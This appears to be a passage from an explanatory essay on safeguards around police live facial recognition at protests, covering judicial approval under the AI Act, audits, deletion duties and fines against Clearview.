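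Approval by a judge is slow, and a march can turn violent in minutes. In urgent cases, the AI Act lets police start using live facial recognition and request approval within 24 hours, but most marches are over by then. A judge who refuses permission the next day can order police to delete the results but cannot undo a stop or an arrest. Judges may also refuse very rarely. American judges approve almost every wiretap application, which may mean that they are lenient or that police only submit strong cases. The best example of a refusal involving a protest is still the failed request over Jerusalem Pride. The annual reports required by the AI Act should eventually show how often European authorities refuse.

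Police worry that published watchlist rules help wanted people avoid the cameras. London's police announce their deployments and still make arrests, which suggests that the effect is small. The Bridges ruling strongly influenced the force's rules, and the force did not scan the Unite the Kingdom march of September 2025. This restraint is real, but it was the force's own choice, and a different commissioner might have interpreted the same intelligence differently.

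Audits can expose police methods and take up officers' time, but the French committee that evaluated the Olympic cameras published detailed results without any obvious harm to security. Parliament still extended the trial. The British tests of the Police National Database had more effect, since a change of software followed. Audits seem more likely to improve a system's accuracy than to end its use, and better accuracy does not help a peaceful marcher whom police intend to identify.

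Police in Hong Kong and elsewhere argue against deletion duties on the grounds that some crimes come to light late. A force could meet most of this concern by keeping footage for cases it has already opened and deleting the rest. Enforcement of deletion has been poor so far. In 2012 the English High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping photographs of people who were not later convicted was unlawful, yet British forces still hold most such pictures. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. The company has no office in the EU and maintains that EU law does not apply to it.

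No protester is publicly known to have used any of these safeguards to get a face match removed from police records. One reason is that police seldom tell people about a match, so almost nobody knows what to ask for.
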